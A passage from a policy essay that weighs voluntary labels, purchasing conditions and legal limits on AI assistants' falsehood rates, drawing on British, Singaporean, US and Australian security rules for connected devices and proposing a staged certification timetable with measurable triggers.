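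A purchasing condition therefore suits Precis. Small hospitals could rely on a shared test, or on an accreditor that requires one. If many of them kept buying uncertified tools, a law should set a minimum standard for all. Approval before release would be harder to justify unless Precis rarely changed, because in the earlier example a six-month approval was worthwhile only for versions that stayed in use for more than 15 months.

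### Tally, the benefits assistant

A claimant who is told the wrong appeal deadline can lose months of income or a home. Claimants ask Tally because they don't know the rules, so they rarely notice when its answers are wrong.

The benefits agency has the money and the expertise to demand proof. But like the housing office earlier, it has little reason to look for errors that discourage claims, and claimants can't take their questions to a different agency. The test can be very good, because most questions about benefit rules have settled answers and the agency has records of what people ask.

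The law should therefore hold the agency to a maximum falsehood rate, which would amount to a purchasing condition the agency can't waive. An outside body should choose the questions and publish the results. Since benefit rules change often, a short test after every change would protect claimants better than one long approval.

### Where people would choose differently

Magpie does the least harm per answer but the most in total, so people can reasonably disagree about what obligation it should face. A legal limit that cut its falsehoods by a fifth would prevent $6 million of harm a year, far more than a test costs. But if Magpie met the limit by declining another 5% of questions, and each lost answer were worth 2 cents to the user, users would lose $10 million.

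Disagreement about Precis is likely to be about how many falsehoods doctors will catch. The table is based on the assumption that they catch 80%. After a year of mostly good summaries, they might read less carefully and catch only 40%, which would triple the harm. Someone who expects this could reasonably want a legal standard now, before hospitals depend on the tool.

Opinions about Tally will depend on how much people trust the government and what claimants would use instead. If ministers have a record of interfering with official statistics, a voluntary label from a charity may be safer than a legal standard that fails the earlier checklist. If claimants would otherwise wait two hours on the phone, an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time may still be an improvement.

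### Britain's security rules for connected devices

Shoppers can't tell whether a doorbell camera is secure, much as Tally's users can't tell whether an answer is false. In October 2016, attackers took over about 100,000 connected devices and used them to knock Twitter, Netflix and other sites offline. The attack relied on devices with default passwords such as "admin", and their owners may never have noticed anything wrong.

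The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for makers of connected devices on 14 October 2018, with 13 guidelines. By 2021, only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow it, out of an estimated 170 that a law would affect, according to DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an assessment by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. It compared three options over ten years:

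| Option | Net benefit, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | £3.7 million | −£28 million to £140 million |
| Compulsory label, showing a pass or a fail | £1,055 million | −£446 million to £6,435 million |
| Compulsory minimum standard | £6,808 million | £379 million to £16,432 million |

The ranking follows largely from the department's assumptions. It assumed that only the 1.8% of manufacturers that had already pledged would use a voluntary label, and that a compulsory standard would halve the number of cybercrime incidents. Low uptake of the code was evidence against a voluntary scheme, but the size of the gap between the options was much more speculative.

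By January 2020 the government no longer trusted the voluntary approach. DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) reports that some respondents objected to a compulsory label because they thought retailers would refuse to stock products with a negative one, and others because they thought labels would make shoppers complacent. The government decided to make three of the 13 guidelines compulsory. Manufacturers would have to avoid universal default passwords, give the public a way to report security flaws and state how long a product would get security updates.

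Many manufacturers would rather be regulated than compete on security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect*. The Act took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code. A manufacturer that breaks it risks a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The Act makes the standard compulsory but doesn't require certification. Manufacturers declare their own compliance, with no outside test, as InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains.

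Compliance has improved, though it's hard to say how much the law contributed. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) tracks whether popular manufacturers worldwide give security researchers a way to report flaws. The share of manufacturers that did so rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 27.1% in 2022, before the law took effect. It dipped to 24% in 2023, when the study greatly expanded its list of manufacturers, then reached 35.6% in 2024 and 40.5% in 2025.

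The sample includes companies that may not sell in Britain, so these figures don't measure compliance with British law. Spot checks at three British retailers are more informative. Every popular brand the researchers checked there had a reporting policy.

*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked manufacturers about all three rules shortly before they took effect. For all their products, 58% of respondents already provided a contact for reporting flaws and 52% met the password rule, but only 27% stated how long updates would last. The true figures were probably lower, because only 33 of the 394 manufacturers identified took part and some refused for fear of revealing that they didn't comply.

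### Singapore's routers and the US Cyber Trust Mark

Singapore launched a four-level label in 2020. It is voluntary for most devices, but every home router on sale there must meet Level 1, whose requirements include unique passwords and software updates. By July 2022 the government had issued 176 labels, 148 of them at Level 1, according to the Atlantic Council (2022). Many went to routers, which already had to meet Level 1, so the total is a poor measure of how many companies would have volunteered. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label.

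In March 2026, Singapore's government announced that it would raise the minimum for routers to Level 2, which adds requirements such as secure data storage. The change should take effect by the end of 2027. MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from the country's digital ministry, cites a 2025 international operation that found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers. Attackers can use an infected router against strangers who had no say in which router its owner bought, so the case for compulsory labelling is stronger for routers than for most other devices.

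Some companies exceed the minimum. In November 2026, a router for the telecoms company Singtel received a three-year Level 4 label, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS Full Product List*.

The United States has so far failed to get its voluntary label into shops. The White House launched the Cyber Trust Mark in January 2025 and compared it to ENERGY STAR (White House, 2025). In June the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused the programme because UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it, had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China. UL stepped down in December (Neenan, 2026).

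In April 2026, the FCC chose the nonprofit ioXt as the new lead administrator of its Cyber Trust Mark label. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) says the agency doesn't intend to fund the work and the label's administrators will share the costs. In October, the FCC proposed that manufacturers renew each product's certification every three years. It is also considering closer checks on baby monitors and security cameras, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The public can comment until 23 December.

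An FCC commissioner hopes that products with the Cyber Trust Mark will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026). The label therefore has no sales record yet to justify making it compulsory or abandoning it. A truthfulness scheme could avoid a similar delay by starting with at least two certifiers, so that it can continue if one has to leave.

Like Britain, Australia has made standards for smart devices compulsory. They replaced its voluntary code on 4 March 2026, according to MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*.

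Anyone can check whether a device manufacturer has published a contact address, but measuring an AI system's falsehood rate means marking thousands of answers. The closest equivalents of Britain's three device security rules would require developers to give users a way to report false answers, say when they will respond and show the date of the latest test. A government could introduce these requirements almost immediately.

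### Why Britain hasn't required certification for AI

Britain has been more cautious with AI. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) calls the British market for third-party checks on AI systems "nascent but growing", with more than 524 companies and a value of £1.01 billion in 2024.

The government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual assessors, certifying particular methods such as bias audits, and accrediting whole companies. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) explains that few technical standards exist for a certifier to apply, and any written now might soon be out of date. Certifying methods could also cost too much for small companies. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the government's view that the market is too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations".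 The government chose to start with assessors' skills and a voluntary code of ethics.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to compulsory certificates for AI systems, which would depend on these companies. Suppose a law covers 100 assistants, each with eight new versions a year. If five certifiers can each test 60 versions a year, they can test 300 of the 800 versions. Developers would have to wait for certificates for the other 500, or certifiers would have to rush their tests.

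Progress since then has been slow. *One year on* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, says the industry still has no agreed description of the skills an assessor needs. Customers also struggle to compare assessors' findings because there are no common benchmarks. A new Centre for AI Measurement, led by Britain's national measurement laboratory, is supposed to help.

Waiting is also risky, because certifiers may never expand unless somebody creates demand, as Californian cities did for green building. The roadmap gives good reasons not to require every developer to get a certificate now, but those reasons are much weaker against a government paying for tests of the assistants it buys.

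### A timetable with measurable triggers

The timetable below is for benefits assistants. Each use should have its own, because a good test for benefits doesn't show that a test for legal advice works. The dates are the earliest possible, and the thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | Obligation | What must be true before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| **1. From 2027** | The label is voluntary, but every developer must accept and answer reports of false answers | Two independent certifiers have published a test with settled answers |
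| **2. From 2028** | Public bodies buy only certified assistants, and other assistants with more than 10,000 users must publish a falsehood rate | Certifiers' agreement score is at least 0.75, and a typical test takes less than four weeks |
| **3. From 2030** | The law sets a maximum falsehood rate | For two years, test and field rates have been within two percentage points for at least 90% of assistants, and the share of certified answers is above 60% or below 20% |
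| **4. From 2032** | Assistants need approval before release | Irreversible harm remains common under stage 3, and versions stay in use long enough to justify the delay |

**Agreement between certifiers.** Simple percentages are misleading here. Suppose two certifiers mark the same answers and each calls 5% of them false. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

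kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the certifiers agree on 95% of answers, kappa is only 0.47. At 98%, it is 0.79, enough for stage 2.

To check whether Tally is as accurate in the field as in testing, a certifier marks 2,000 test answers and 2,000 randomly chosen answers to real claimants, with personal details removed. If Tally's true error rate is 5% in both settings, there is a less than 1% chance that the measured rates will differ by more than two percentage points. If the true rate is 5% in testing but 8% in the field, that chance is about 90%.

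**Share of answers certified.** The regulator should count answers, not products, because otherwise ten tiny certified assistants and one enormous uncertified one would count as 91% coverage. Stage 3 can start when the share is above 60% or below 20%. If certified assistants already give most answers, a legal limit won't disrupt the market much. If hardly any developers apply even though the test works, the voluntary approach has failed, as it did with Britain's code. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, similarly suggests that the least engaged companies may need top-down rules. The lower threshold also prevents developers from blocking the law by boycotting the label. Between the two thresholds, the scheme is working to some extent and the government can wait.

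Writing the triggers into law from the start would save time. Britain took more than five years to go from a code to a law in force, and AI developers may release dozens of models in that time. Fixed triggers, like the EU's for rescaling energy labels, also make it harder for successful companies to delay a change.

The government should also say in advance when it will loosen the rules:

- **Certifiers stop agreeing.** If kappa falls below 0.6, the regulator suspends the maximum rate. This threshold is lower than the one for starting stage 2, so that small changes don't switch the rule on and off.
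- **The test stops matching real use.** If the gap exceeds two points for more than a quarter of assistants, developers only have to publish their rates until certifiers have fixed the test.
- **Certifiers can't keep up.** If the typical wait exceeds eight weeks, developers may release updates after a short test.
- **Competition falls without a benefit.** If a third of developers leave the market in a year and field falsehood rates don't improve, the scheme goes back one stage.
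- **Officials interfere.** If a minister changes a reference answer, the certificate becomes voluntary until an independent panel has reviewed the test.

Developers should keep publishing falsehood rates when the regulator suspends a limit, unless the rates have become unreliable. Stages 3 and 4 should expire after three years unless the regulator shows that they have reduced falsehoods in real use.

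### Incumbents and outdated tests

The largest developers will probably be the first to join a voluntary scheme, since they can spare staff for committees and afford the tests. They might favour test questions that suit their systems. Stage 3 would then turn their preferences into law, and Leland's model suggests that they would gain from a standard their smaller rivals can't meet.

Starting with a compulsory rule wouldn't remove this influence, because large companies also lobby legislators, who would have no test results to compare with the companies' claims. A voluntary stage doesn't have to leave the drafting to industry either. A British government department and the national cybersecurity agency wrote the code for connected devices together, after consulting more than 100 companies, academics and other groups.

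A regulator can also look for bias in the results. Suppose large and small developers' assistants are both wrong 4% of the time in real use. If 90% of the large developers' assistants pass the test and only 60% of the small developers' do, the test probably favours large developers. Certifiers can become entrenched too, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns against accreditation requirements that keep new ones out. The cost of testing would still favour large developers, so the government should pay for small developers' first tests.

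A second objection is that early rules will preserve poor tests. When Britain consulted on its device law, one respondent feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies met the three compulsory guidelines and ignored the other ten. The government replied that it intended to add more. In August 2026, it was still asking businesses how the first rules were working, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026). Panesar and colleagues also found signs of minimal compliance. Of the 199 manufacturers that offered a way to report flaws, 63 didn't say when they would respond, although British law requires them to.

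Revising device security rules slowly does limited damage because a unique password is still useful ten years later, but questions that test truthfulness can go out of date within months. The law should therefore define what certifiers measure, such as false answers to claimants' questions, and let them replace the questions for every test. This gives certifiers more discretion than if the law set the questions, so developers and claimants need a quick way to challenge the answers certifiers count as correct.
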